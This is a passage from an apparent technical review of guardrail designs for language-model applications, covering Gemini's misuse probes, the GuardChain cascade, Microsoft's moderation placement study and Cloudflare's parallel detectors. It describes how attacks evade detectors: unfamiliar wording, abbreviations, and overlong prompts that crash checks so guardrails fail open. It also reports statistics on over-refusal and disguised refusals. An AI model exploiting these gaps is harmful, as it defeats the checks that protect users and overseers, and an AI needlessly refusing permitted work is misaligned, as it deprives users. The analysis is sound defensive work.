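The automated search also found an unintended attack, which used prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The scoring counted the missing replies as successful attacks. The researchers fixed the scoring, but the same attack would work against a guardrail that lets prompts through when its detector fails to respond.

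### Probes in Gemini since then

The study's findings informed Google's decision to put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. Google released a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the model's safeguards. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi lists the checks that run while the model is in use, including prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, "introspection probes", regular expressions, YARA rules (patterns that security teams use to recognise malware) and monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The introspection probes were probably developed from the ones in the study, since Kramár and colleagues credit a team called Gemini Introspection with adding probes to the live product.

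Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks. The first analyses the request and the surrounding conversation, the second uses internal components to catch harmful inputs that look harmless, and the third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. thezvi complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets, so it is unclear to outsiders whether Google uses the two-threshold rule in its live systems.

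Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google is giving a group of trusted cyber defenders a version of the model without the cyber guardrails. These are the users a cyberattack detector is most likely to block by mistake, and Google has chosen not to rely on a better threshold for them.

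## GuardChain: a pattern filter, a small classifier and a large one in sequence

A company that rents its model through an API can't use a probe like Google's. The usual advice for such a company is simpler: run the text check that needs the least compute first, and run a stronger one only when the first is unsure. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested that advice with GuardChain, a three-stage chain that screens prompts for jailbreaks. GuardChain has no behavioural detector, but it shows how a lightweight first stage can keep later stages from seeing some prompts.

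### Three stages behind one interface

The first stage uses regular expressions to match typical injection phrases and fragments of system commands in under a millisecond. The second runs on an ordinary processor and gives each word in a prompt a weight that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with its frequency across the training data. LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then turns the weights into a probability that the prompt is an attack. The third stage is Mamba-130M, a neural network with about 129 million parameters that runs on a graphics processor (GPU).

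Every stage returns a verdict (block, allow or escalate), a score from 0 to 1 and optional notes, so a team can replace one stage without changing the others. A session detector would fit this interface awkwardly, because its score covers more than the current prompt.

A stage blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one that scores below 0.35 and escalates the rest. This is Google's two-threshold rule with a fixed margin of 0.15 on either side of 0.5, instead of thresholds fitted to data. The fixed margin works badly for some tasks. On toxic comments, LightGBM's best cut-off was 0.15, so the band around it ran from 0 to 0.30. No comment can score below 0, so the stage could not allow any, and the chain escalated 99.5% of them. Majhi and colleagues recommend a separate margin for each task.

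### The three tests

The team collected 43,523 distinct prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them attacks. For the familiar test, they mixed all nine sources and held back 5,924 prompts. For the unseen test, they trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on 3,296 prompts from the other five. The altered test used the familiar prompts with random changes to their characters.

The main measure is F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. On the unseen test, the full chain had 99.5% precision and 40.2% recall, for an F1 of 0.573. F1 does not count the harmless prompts that a check correctly lets through. Because 97% of the prompts in the unseen test are attacks, a check that blocks everything would score 0.985.

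| Arrangement | F1, familiar | F1, altered | F1, unseen | Mean time, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.412 | 49 ms |
| Patterns, then LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.942 | 0.435 | 32 ms |
| Patterns, LightGBM, then Mamba | 0.911 | 0.942 | 0.573 | 33 ms |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 24 ms |
| Block everything | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.985 | – |

### Familiar prompts: cheaper, but slower and less accurate

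On familiar prompts, the patterns settled 18%, LightGBM settled 80% and only 1.9% reached Mamba. Yet the chain took longer than Mamba alone, because LightGBM needs about twice Mamba's time. Chen (2026) found the same in *COGNIT-Guard* with a different pair of models. A word-count classifier settled 123 of 130 queries, but the chain averaged 41.6 milliseconds, against 21.8 for the stronger model alone. A check that costs little money to run can still be slow. Among the classifiers in the GuardChain study, a support vector machine (SVM) would have been a better first stage for most teams. It also works from word counts, took 3.4 milliseconds and scored 0.964.

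The paper reports that the chain cuts cost by up to five times, but that ratio compares LightGBM, at an estimated $2.77 per million prompts, with Gemma-2B, a larger neural model, at $13.54. On the unseen test, the paper gives the chain's cost as $3.58, a saving of 1.9 times over Mamba's $6.80. This counts only the stage that made the final decision on each prompt. Escalated prompts also go through LightGBM, and counting both stages raises the cost to about $4.15, which reduces the saving to 1.6 times.

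These prices come from local timings and Amazon's list prices, with the GPU handling one prompt at a time, whereas busy servers group requests. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured 51 to 54 requests a second for guards about the size of Mamba handling requests singly, and 193 a second for a compact model handling them in groups. A gain like that could eliminate a 1.6-fold saving.

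The patterns made the chain less accurate. LightGBM alone made 199 errors on familiar prompts, while the chain made about 600, judging by its F1 of 0.909. The patterns settled 1,051 prompts that no later stage reviewed, so most of the extra errors are probably harmless prompts that contained a listed phrase. The altered test supports this explanation, because the patterns settled only about 4.5% of prompts there and F1 barely fell. Passing matched prompts to a later stage instead of blocking them would probably avoid most of these false blocks.

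Adding a component can also change how the others behave. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combined seven jailbreak defences that tended to refuse the same harmless prompts. When the defences were tested separately, 60% of the prompts in a test set were refused by at least one of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. The assembled stack refused 83% because the defences interacted, which combining the separate results would not have shown.

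### How much the errors overlapped

The argument for putting Mamba behind a word-count classifier, here an SVM, is that the two make different mistakes. Majhi and colleagues found that the SVM and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors on familiar prompts, and concluded that they fail on disjoint inputs.

That conclusion is too strong. The SVM got about 225 of the 5,924 prompts wrong and Mamba about 249. If the 23% refers to all prompts that at least one of them got wrong, they shared about 89 errors, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on about 9 prompts. Mamba was still right on roughly 60% of the prompts the SVM got wrong, but a chain benefits only if the SVM's scores on those prompts fall inside the escalation band.

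In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), most of a cheap judge model's errors were among its low-confidence verdicts. Escalating 23% of 4,850 items to GPT-6 gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for using GPT-6 on every item, at a third of the cost.

### Attacks that never reached the strong stage

On unseen sources, the patterns and LightGBM together missed 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72%). The chain escalates prompts that score near 0.5, but most of the missed attacks scored below 0.35, so it allowed them immediately. Sending 20% of the prompts to Mamba recovered 397 attacks and raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, but the chain still missed 1,910.

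The paper counts all 2,307 attacks as confident errors that skipped the last stage, Mamba. But Mamba recovered 397 of them, so at most 1,910, or 60% of all attacks, can have skipped it. If nearly all of those did, even a perfect third stage could not have raised recall much above 40%.

This happens because a word-count classifier has no weights for words that never appeared in its training data, so those words add nothing to the score. An attack phrased in new vocabulary therefore gets a low score instead of a middling one. The chain cannot distinguish text that contains nothing suspicious from text made up of unfamiliar words.

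Mamba alone did far better on these attacks, missing about 80, but it also blocked roughly 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set, while the full chain blocked 7. The harmless prompts all came from a single source, so neither number predicts the false positive rate in live use. Mamba's recall may also be inflated if its training data included prompts from the five test sources. Gemma-2B's score on this test rose from 0.795 when trained on the other four sources to 0.997 when trained on a mixture of all nine.

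Like word-count classifiers, the activation probes that David and colleagues tested did worse on datasets left out of their training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a likely reason. Many of the 18 datasets in Fomin's tests contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Rebalancing the data and several other standard corrections did not close the performance gap.

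In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a small image classifier that passed low-confidence pictures to a larger one. As they gradually degraded the pictures, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, and the escalation rate fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%. An operator who watched only the escalation rate would have concluded that the pictures were getting easier.

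### DoorDash's SafeChat

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, runs a similar chain on the messages that customers and couriers send each other. Its engineer Bruna Pereira said in *SafeChat*, a conference talk published in August 2026, that they send more than 4 million messages a day. A language model takes 2 to 10 seconds per call, which makes it too slow and too expensive to run on every message, so DoorDash trained a small classifier that answers within 100 milliseconds about 90% of the time. The system delivers messages with an "unsafe" score of 0.5 or lower and sends the rest, fewer than 10%, to a language model for review.

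This classifier can only clear a message or pass it on, whereas GuardChain's early stages can also block, so it can't cause the kind of false block that GuardChain's patterns probably did. The language model gives separate scores for qualities such as threat, profanity and sexual content, and the response depends on severity. The system censors a swear word, blocks an insult, and for a threat also offers the other person a free cancellation. DoorDash found roughly 50% fewer incidents of verbal abuse after the launch than before it. Few guardrail studies report results on actual harm, as this one does, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

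Pereira's earlier blog post, *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), instead reports that the small classifier settles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 of 4 million for the language model. The talk puts the share of unsafe messages at a small single-digit percentage. If 2% were unsafe and only 0.2% of all messages reached the language model, the classifier would be clearing at least nine in ten unsafe messages. The figures probably describe different periods or different definitions of "unsafe", so a team shouldn't plan its budget around either escalation rate.

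In production, DoorDash's SafeChat has had GuardChain's central failure. Its classifier cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the language model, which might have understood them. DoorDash learned of such gaps when people complained to support staff. It then collected examples and retrained the classifier, which is now in its ninth version.

A shop's chatbot would get fewer complaints of this kind than a courier's chat, where the victim of abuse can report it. When a user talks a chatbot into revealing other people's addresses, nobody in the conversation has a reason to complain.

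DoorDash also found a fixable cause of overconfidence. The first training set contained very bad messages and ordinary ones, with little in between, so the classifier's scores were almost binary, and an escalation band around 0.5 would catch very little. For the next round, the team used a slow commercial moderation service to label messages by degree, and the scores became more gradual.

### Ways to catch confident errors

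The simplest remedy is to widen the escalation margin. On unseen sources, widening GuardChain's margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573 and added 3.5 milliseconds of latency. An appendix tests wider margins on altered text. With LightGBM first, a margin of 0.35 escalated 34% of prompts and raised F1 to 0.65, compared with an F1 of 0.35 at the narrowest margin. With the SVM first, the same margin escalated 55% of prompts and F1 reached 0.82. Mamba alone scored 0.927 on that text, so the chain with the SVM first did worse than Mamba even though it sent more than half the prompts to the GPU.

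Those appendix figures conflict with the main results, where LightGBM alone scored 0.948 on altered text. Perhaps the higher figure came from a version trained on altered prompts and the lower from one that wasn't. If so, LightGBM's 26-point lead over Gemma on altered text depends on developers knowing the alterations in advance.

A learned router replaces the fixed band with a small model that predicts which prompts need the stronger stage. *SafeRoute* (2025) trained one to choose between a small and a large guard model, on the reasoning that a router should learn which prompts the small model gets wrong. Majhi and colleagues also tested a learned router. On familiar prompts, it escalated 1.1% and reached an F1 of 0.980, against 0.971 for the fixed band. On altered text, it escalated 0.4% and its F1 fell to 0.31, below the 0.35 of the small classifier alone. The router had learned not to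 escalate prompts with confident scores, because those scores were usually right in its training data.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) had more success on datasets not used in training. It trains a separate model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is wrong. The best versions, which show worked examples to a language model, were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than always trusting the guardrail. They also need much more computation than the smaller versions, so running one on every cleared message would use up much of the computation that the low-compute stage saves.

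For word-count classifiers, Majhi and colleagues suggest widening the band when a prompt contains many words absent from the training data. They haven't tested this, but it targets the cause directly and takes almost no computation. It would do little against an attack phrased in ordinary words.

Random sampling sends a fixed share of confidently cleared messages to the stronger stage. It is a poor substitute for the band. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), escalating the least confident third of a small model's decisions gave 6.5 points more accuracy than escalating the same number at random, assuming that the next stage corrected every error it received. But some of the model's security errors had a confidence of 1.0, so no band would escalate them, while a random sample would include some in proportion to its size. Sampling 5% of GuardChain's clearances on unseen sources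 would have caught about 93 of the 1,910 missed attacks.

Sampling is therefore more useful as an alarm than as a defence, and it works as an alarm only if the stronger check rarely flags harmless messages. Suppose the shop's first stage clears 900,000 messages a day and the shop sends 1% of them, or 9,000, to the stronger check. A new kind of attack adds 1,000 messages a day, and the first stage clears them all with high confidence. About ten of them end up in the sample. If the stronger check has a false positive rate of 5%, it normally flags about 450 harmless messages a day, give or take 20, so ten more flags would go unnoticed. At a rate of 0.1%, it normally flags about nine, so ten more would roughly double the count. With the 5% rate, people would have to read the flagged messages to notice the attack.

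### A cheap text check in front of a behavioural detector

Widening the band would not help a behavioural detector placed after the first stage, because the shop's polite cancellations should score near 0 on any check of wording.

In a small test, the GuardChain researchers built 500 five-turn conversations that escalated step by step and ended with a known attack. In 71% of them, the SVM flagged nothing until the final turn, so a session monitor that received only flagged messages would have had no earlier history to judge. LightGBM flagged every conversation, half of them by the second turn, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fixed templates they used to write the escalation.

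Cleared messages should still enter the session history, as in the worked example. If the behavioural detector takes a lot of compute, such as a language model that reads the transcript, the shop can start it after a set number of turns or tool calls instead of after a suspicious message.

Random sampling also has to select whole sessions instead of individual messages, because a behavioural detector needs consecutive messages. With a 10% sample of messages, the chance that all six cancellations reach the detector is one in a million, compared with one in ten for a 10% sample of sessions.

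## Microsoft: one moderation service placed before the model, after it, or both

GuardChain failed because many attacks never reached its strongest check. One way to avoid that is to screen both the user's prompt and the model's reply on every turn. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, does this by default, filtering for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm with the threshold at medium severity.

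*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how many good answers an application loses when it moderates both before and after the model. The team works at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They tested a moderation API, not a behavioural detector, but any detector that judges a request before the model answers could cause the same kind of loss.

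### Counting how turns end

Hu and colleagues measure how each turn ends for the customer, whereas most guardrail tests count a detector's right and wrong verdicts. Usefulness is the share of all turns in which the customer sees a safe, relevant answer, and Harmful Exposure is the share in which the customer sees a harmful one. A blocked turn counts towards neither, so a filter that blocked half the turns at random would halve both, and the two measures need to be read together.

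Annotators scored relevance from 1 to 3, and an answer counted as relevant if it scored 2 or above. A refusal can count as relevant if it refers to what the user asked, but "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" scores 1.

The benchmark has 1,250 single-turn English conversations. Trained annotators wrote the prompts by hand and made about half of them harmful, far more than in real traffic. The team sent 289 prompts to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1 with no filter, and people labelled each prompt and reply separately. A text counted as harmful if it reached medium severity in any of the four categories. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, set to block at medium severity in every position.

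| Placement | Turns blocked | Harmless prompts among them | Usefulness | Harmful Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 94.00% | 3.68% |
| Input only | 622 | 41 | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Response only | 120 | 26 | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Input and response | 651 | 65 | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Without a filter, 1,175 turns ended usefully and 46 showed a harmful answer. The response check alone blocked 16 of the harmful answers and 104 of the useful ones. Adding the input check to the response check stopped another 18 harmful answers and lost another 498 useful ones, or about 28 useful answers for each harmful one stopped. Adding the response check to the input check stopped another 4 harmful answers and lost another 25 useful ones, or about 6 for each.

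Much of the input check's low exposure comes from showing fewer answers. Of the answers customers saw, 2.55% were harmful with the input check alone and 2.65% with the response check alone, compared with 3.68% with no filter.

The two checks used the same service but caught somewhat different answers. Of the 46 harmful answers, the input check let through 16, the response check let through 30, and 12 got past both. If the checks' errors were independent, about 10 would have got past both, though 46 answers are too few to establish independence. On these numbers, using both checks catches more harmful answers than using either alone, but it isn't worthwhile because it also blocks too many good answers.

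### The model had already handled most risky prompts

The input check classified prompts well, flagging 581 of the 618 harmful prompts (94%) and 41 of the 632 harmless ones (6.5%). But without the check, the models gave harmful replies to only 37 of the harmful prompts. They replied safely to the other 581 (coincidentally the same number the check flagged) by declining, correcting the user or answering the harmless part of the question. Most of the check's flags therefore duplicated the models' own safety training and replaced a reasonable answer with an error message.

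A better classifier would not fix this. Even an input check that blocked all 618 harmful prompts and nothing else would have left at most 623 useful answers, a Usefulness of just under 50%. It would also have let through nine harmful answers to harmless prompts. In one, the prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 added a description of how it crushes fingers.

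Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, found the same problem in models that accept images as well as text. They retrained LoD, an existing detector that reads a model's hidden states, on their own examples, labelled by whether the model's answer was harmful. On the LLaVA model, wrong refusals fell from 62.5% to 11.2%, but missed harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. On Qwen 3.5, wrong refusals fell from 63.9% to 13.0%, and misses rose only from zero to 0.3%. Their own detector, OutGuard, predicts from hidden states whether the coming answer will be harmful, and did better than the retrained LoD on both models. It still refused about 60% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous.

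The shop's worked example also ignored the model's own refusals, because it counted harmful messages rather than harmful answers. If the shop's model behaved like the two in the Microsoft benchmark, the 200 harmful messages that its stack missed each day would produce about 12 harmful answers. The new detector would catch 120 of those messages, preventing about 7 harmful answers, but it would also make 19,780 false blocks. That is roughly 2,700 false blocks per harmful answer prevented, compared with 165 per harmful message caught.

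That estimate is too pessimistic for a shop under determined attack, because the benchmark's prompts were plain requests and statements, not jailbreaks. Anthropic's unguarded model refused few of the jailbreaks in the 2025 tests, so an input check against them would overlap much less with the model's own refusals. The estimate also doesn't apply to misuse that the model has no reason to refuse. Safety training doesn't make a model decline a polite request to cancel order 126, so a detector that counts cancellations overlaps very little with the model's refusals.

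A team can measure the overlap by adding a step to the shadow-mode test in the worked example. In a test environment, the team would let the model answer the messages that only the new detector flags, then count the harmful answers and actions.

### Choosing a placement by a ceiling on harm

Hu and colleagues recommend choosing a placement for each application by setting the highest acceptable Harmful Exposure, discarding the placements that exceed it, and picking the most useful of the rest.

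They repeated the comparison on ToxicChat, a public set of 5,654 prompts that people sent to chatbots. GPT-5 wrote the replies, a small filter released with the dataset replaced Azure's, and language models did the labelling. The response check alone was again the most useful, at 92.55%, against 84.31% for the input check alone and 83.20% for both. Adding the input check to the response check lost 22 useful answers for each harmful answer stopped, close to the 28 on the first benchmark. The filter's developers had trained it on 2,801 of the prompts, but the placements ranked in the same order on the other 2,853.

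| Most useful placement | If the ceiling on the Microsoft benchmark is | If the ceiling on ToxicChat is |
|---|---|---|
| Response only | 2.40% or higher | 0.62% or higher |
| Input only | 1.28% to just under 2.40% | 0.28% to just under 0.62% |
| Input and response | 0.96% to just under 1.28% | 0.19% to just under 0.28% |
| None of the three | below 0.96% | below 0.19% |

The ceilings depend on how much of the traffic is harmful, so a team that reuses the rule would need to recalculate them for its own traffic. The cut-offs are also imprecise. The double check's 0.96% is 12 turns in 1,250, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55% to 1.67%, which includes the input check's 1.28%.

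Changing the severity threshold didn't change which placement was most useful. When the team set both the filter and the definition of harm to high severity, the response check blocked 1.8% of turns but, judging by the published rates, none of the seven high-severity answers.

The team replayed 150,454 production inputs from two days to compare the double check with the response check alone. Dropping the input check cut blocked turns from about 224 to 172, and blocked turns that began with a harmless prompt from about 178 to 140. Harmful answers shown rose from about 118 to 120, a difference small enough to be noise. Automatic graders supplied all the labels because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the messages. Without relevance labels, the team couldn't calculate Usefulness.

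On these counts, about four in five blocked turns started with a harmless prompt under either arrangement. This is the same base-rate problem as in the worked example, although some of those turns may have had a harmful reply.

### When a response check comes too late

The case for checking only the response assumes that the application does nothing with it until the check has finished. But many chatbots display replies word by word as the model writes them, so the application has to either delay the text or show it unchecked. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both options. By default, Azure holds the text back, checks it and releases it in chunks. In asynchronous mode, it shows the text immediately and sends a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, and the application then has to remove what the customer has already seen. The median reply in the Microsoft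 benchmark was 988 characters long, so a customer could finish reading a typical reply before the warning came.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same choice for Amazon's guardrails. The guardrails' asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, so a shop that relies on them to hide customers' addresses can't use it.

Streaming guards, such as the monitor SCM and Qwen3Guard's token-by-token version, try to avoid the choice by judging partial text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes training SCM on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level labels. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate, from the text so far, whether the likely continuations are harmful. However, *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that a streaming guard can cut off a reply that looked bad at the start but would have stayed safe, or wait until the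 harmful part is on the screen.

An output check can run too late when the assistant has tools. If the shop's assistant cancels order 123 and then writes "I've cancelled your order", the check runs on that sentence after the cancellation has gone through, so blocking it only hides the cancellation from the customer. Microsoft's tool-call check would run before the cancellation, but it is still in preview and works only for agents. In the guided setup for agents, Microsoft asks whether the agent can take consequential actions, such as sending email or changing records, and if so adds controls on those actions.

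The benchmark covers only single-turn chats without tools, and Hu and colleagues warn that its ordering may not hold for agents or longer conversations. It seems reasonable for the shop to check replies after the model writes them and actions before they run. A detector that counts cancellations belongs with the action checks.

### Rewriting a flagged answer instead of blocking it

The response check still blocked 104 useful answers to stop 16 harmful ones. Hu and colleagues tried replacing the block with a repair, which works in four steps:

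1. The filter flags the model's reply.
2. Small probes sort the user's request by whether it deserves a refusal or a rewritten answer, and by subject.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, writes the replacement, using a prompt chosen to suit the sorting.
4. The filter checks the replacement once and blocks it if it flags it again.

In the public version, the probes read the activations of Qwen3-4B, not of the model that wrote the original reply, so a company that accesses its main model through an API can use them if it runs a small open model itself.

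Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%, and blocked turns fell from 120 to 3. People read all 117 replacements that customers would have seen and judged every one safe and relevant. Usefulness was slightly higher than with no filter (94.00%), because the rewriter also turned harmful answers into safe ones. On ToxicChat, Usefulness rose from 92.55% to 95.99%.

Harmful Exposure stayed at the same 30 turns. The filter never flagged those answers, so they never reached the rewriter, and the count could only have changed if a rewrite had turned out harmful. Rewriting can recover blocked answers but can't compensate for a filter that misses about two-thirds of harmful answers. The second check is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used an automated search to find prompts whose output would pass that particular filter. A team that changes its filter has to run the search again.

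Speed depends on how the system sorts requests. When GPT-5-mini did the sorting, sorting and rewriting together took 13.8 seconds on average. With probes they took 0.47 seconds, of which sorting accounted for 0.06. The 29-fold gap overstates what probes save, because having Qwen3-4B sort and rewrite in a single call took about 1.5 seconds with similar Usefulness. None of these times includes the original reply or the filter calls. Calls to Azure's filter averaged 1.07 to 2.22 seconds each, so checking the replacement probably takes longer than writing it. Only the 9.6% of turns with a flagged reply go through this stage, and the share would be far smaller on ordinary traffic.

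### What the rewrites lost

Most of the recovered turns are refusals. The probes sent 83 of the 120 flagged replies down the refusal route and 37 down the rewriting route, so at least 80 of the 117 replacements that passed were refusals worded to fit the request. They count as useful because they name the problem and suggest an alternative. Rewritten answers can account for no more than about 3 of the 9.4 points gained. A customer may well prefer a polite explanation to an error message, but they still don't get the answer they would have had without the filter.

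Some replacements were worse than the original replies. One user wrote that Hindus were less successful because they were not intelligent. The model's reply, which annotators had labelled safe, rebutted the claim with evidence about education and economic opportunity. The filter flagged it anyway, and the system replaced it with a short statement, counted as equally useful, that the request violated its policy.

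The measure is just as lenient in the public version. An automatic judge found that 31 of the 146 replies sent for rewriting (21%) were disguised refusals. The team compared four versions, and the one that skipped sorting and told the model to rewrite everything had the most useful outcomes, but 46% of its rewrites were disguised refusals.

The most serious loss appeared when Hu and colleagues read 109 of the replacements. Refusals had shrunk from an average of 326 words to 61, and in some conversations close to self-harm the replacement left out a crisis hotline or similar resource that the original reply had included. They did not count the self-harm conversations they reviewed, so it is unclear how often this happens. Neither of their measures would detect the omission, because the shorter reply is still safe and relevant. They recommend policies specific to sensitive subjects, together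 with human oversight. A simple fixed rule could also restore the crisis information whenever the filter's self-harm category fires, though they didn't test this.

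## Cloudflare: detectors run in parallel, and the price of running the same check twice

Microsoft's benchmark measured how many useful answers an application loses by checking twice. A second check also adds expense and delay. The delay depends on whether the checks run one after another or together. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, runs them together. Its Firewall for AI, since renamed AI Security for Apps, reads prompts on their way to an application. It works with any model because it needs only the text of the request.

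### Every detector runs on every prompt

Cloudflare sends each incoming prompt to several detection modules at the same time. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, describe one that finds personal information and another that uses Llama Guard 3 to look for unsafe topics. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) adds modules for prompt injection and for topics each customer defines, such as questions about a competitor's products.

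The visitor waits only for the slowest module, but each added module is another chance that one will be slow. Radwan and Deschamps's conclusion that delay doesn't grow as Cloudflare adds detectors is therefore only roughly true. If each module takes more than half a second on 1% of prompts, independently of the others, then about 3% of prompts take longer than half a second with three modules, and almost 10% do with ten.

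Cloudflare waits at most two seconds, then carries on with the results it has, so a very slow module leads to a missing result instead of a longer delay.

This design uses more compute than a cascade because Llama Guard reads every prompt, even one that already has the worst possible injection score. But no early module can wrongly clear a prompt, as GuardChain's did, and a team gets every module's result for the same prompts, which it needs to measure overlap.

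The modules scan only JSON requests, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* documentation, and they don't read the model's replies. When Cloudflare can't tell which part of a request is the prompt, it scans the whole request, so a customer's name in another field can set off the personal-information detector.

### Rules decide what to do with the results

The modules only attach their results to the request as fields. Each customer writes rules that use those fields to block the request, log it or make the sender pass an extra test. For prompt injection, the field is a score from 1 to 99, and lower scores mean greater danger, the reverse of OpenAI's moderation scores. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* suggests starting the first rule in shadow mode, where it logs prompts that score below 40 but doesn't block them.

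Because detection is separate from the decision, one result can lead to different actions. In Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules*, a financial company accepts card numbers from its own staff, identified by their network, and blocks them from everyone else. A team can also change a threshold without retraining anything, and apply the new threshold to logged scores to see how many more requests it would block.

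The rules are also a good place to add a behavioural signal. Cloudflare separately gives traffic a bot score for whether it seems to come from a person or a program, and lower scores are again more suspicious. One sample rule blocks any prompt with an injection score below 20. Another blocks prompts with an injection score below 30 if the bot score is below 20. With both rules in force, a prompt with an injection score of 25 is blocked only if it seems to come from a bot. This is a rough version of the combined likelihood ratio in the worked example, with thresholds set by hand.

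Cloudflare says that combining signals significantly reduces false positives, but gives no figures. A rule that requires several signals at once also lets some attacks through. One sample rule requires a low injection score, a low bot score and an origin outside the United States, so on its own it would miss a bot inside the country.

Rate limits can also use the injection score. For example, the shop could slow down anyone who sends five prompts scoring below 40 within ten minutes, which turns a per-message check into a simple session detector. This still wouldn't detect a customer who cancels many orders through polite requests.

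By default, Cloudflare answers a blocked request with a web page, which a chat window built to read JSON can't display. Unless the shop replaces that page with a short message in the right format, a wrongly blocked customer may see only a broken chat.

### When a detector is late or fails

Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* states that an injection score of 100 means the request wasn't scored. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore fails open, letting unscored prompts through. The choice of 100 is awkward because 99 is the safest possible score, so any rule that treats high scores as safe will also treat an unscored prompt as safe.

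A shop that wants to fail closed has to write a second rule that blocks or challenges requests to the chat's address that score 100. This is harder with yes-or-no fields, such as the one for personal information. They have no spare value, so a module that never finished probably looks the same as one that found nothing.

Failing open is usually better if failures are rare and random. Suppose the shop's new detector times out on 1,000 messages a day, one of them harmful. The existing stack still checks them all, and it misses the harmful one about one day in five. Blocking every timed-out message would stop the harmful messages that the stack misses, but would also block about 990 more harmless messages a day, or almost 5,000 for each extra harmful one stopped. In an hour-long outage, failing open would let through about five harmful messages that the new detector would have caught, while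 failing closed would block more than 41,000 harmless ones.

These numbers don't hold if an attacker can cause the failure, for instance with overlong prompts like the ones that crashed Google's servers. Most of the timed-out messages could then be harmful. Limiting prompt length would help, and so would counting timeouts per account, because honest customers should rarely cause several in a row.

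The shop can also treat text and actions differently when the detector is down. It can hold an order cancellation until the detector recovers or a person approves it, and let the assistant keep answering questions in the meantime.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a separate product that passes requests to model providers, has its own guardrails. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the guard model doesn't answer, the gateway lets the request through unchecked when the customer chose only to flag harmful categories, but blocks it when the customer set even one category to "block". With a blocking category set, a guard model that is available 99.9% of the time makes the assistant unavailable for about 43 minutes a month.

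### Running a check alongside the model

A check can also run at the same time as the model it protects. OpenAI's Agents SDK does this by default for input checks, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. If a check trips, the run stops with an error, but by then the model may have used paid tokens or run a tool.

By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit runs input checks before it calls the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes an experimental option, speculative generation, that starts the input checks and the model together. If the checks finish first and find a problem, the toolkit cancels the call to the model. If the model finishes first, the toolkit holds the reply until the checks finish and discards it if they find the request unsafe. Output checks still run afterwards.

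| Toolkit and setting | When the model starts | What may have happened before an input check blocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, default | with the check | the model has used tokens, and tools may have run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, blocking | after the check | nothing |
| NeMo Guardrails, default | after the check | nothing |
| NeMo Guardrails, speculative | with the check | the model has used tokens |

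If the assistant only answers questions, starting early is usually worthwhile. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe. Suppose the same share of the shop's million daily messages were unsafe, each reply cost $0.002 and the check took half a second (the cost and the time are invented). Starting early would waste at most $40 a day. It would save half a second on each of the 980,000 safe messages, as long as the model takes longer than the check.

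A check that runs in parallel can trigger too late to stop a tool call. For example, the shop's assistant might cancel order 123 after 300 milliseconds when the check doesn't trigger until 500. OpenAI's tool guardrails avoid this by running before each call. They can reject the call and let the conversation continue, or stop the run.

Tool guardrails cover only functions that the developer has defined, not built-in tools such as the one that runs shell commands. An agent with built-in tools needs either an input check that finishes before the model starts or a pause for human approval, which OpenAI recommends before shell commands and other actions with side effects.

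Checks that change the text also have to finish before the model starts, because masking an email address is pointless once the model has read it. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library masks text in a "preflight" stage and runs jailbreak detection alongside the model. NVIDIA warns against running input checks in parallel with each other if they alter the text, because the result can depend on which one finishes first.

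In NeMo Guardrails, adding a custom detector can slow down the existing checks. Speculative generation needs a newer engine that supports only certain built-in checks, for content safety, topics and jailbreaks. If the configuration includes a custom check, the toolkit issues a warning and falls back to the older engine, so a team that added its own session detector this way would lose speculative generation for all its input checks. Developers can set an option that raises an error instead.

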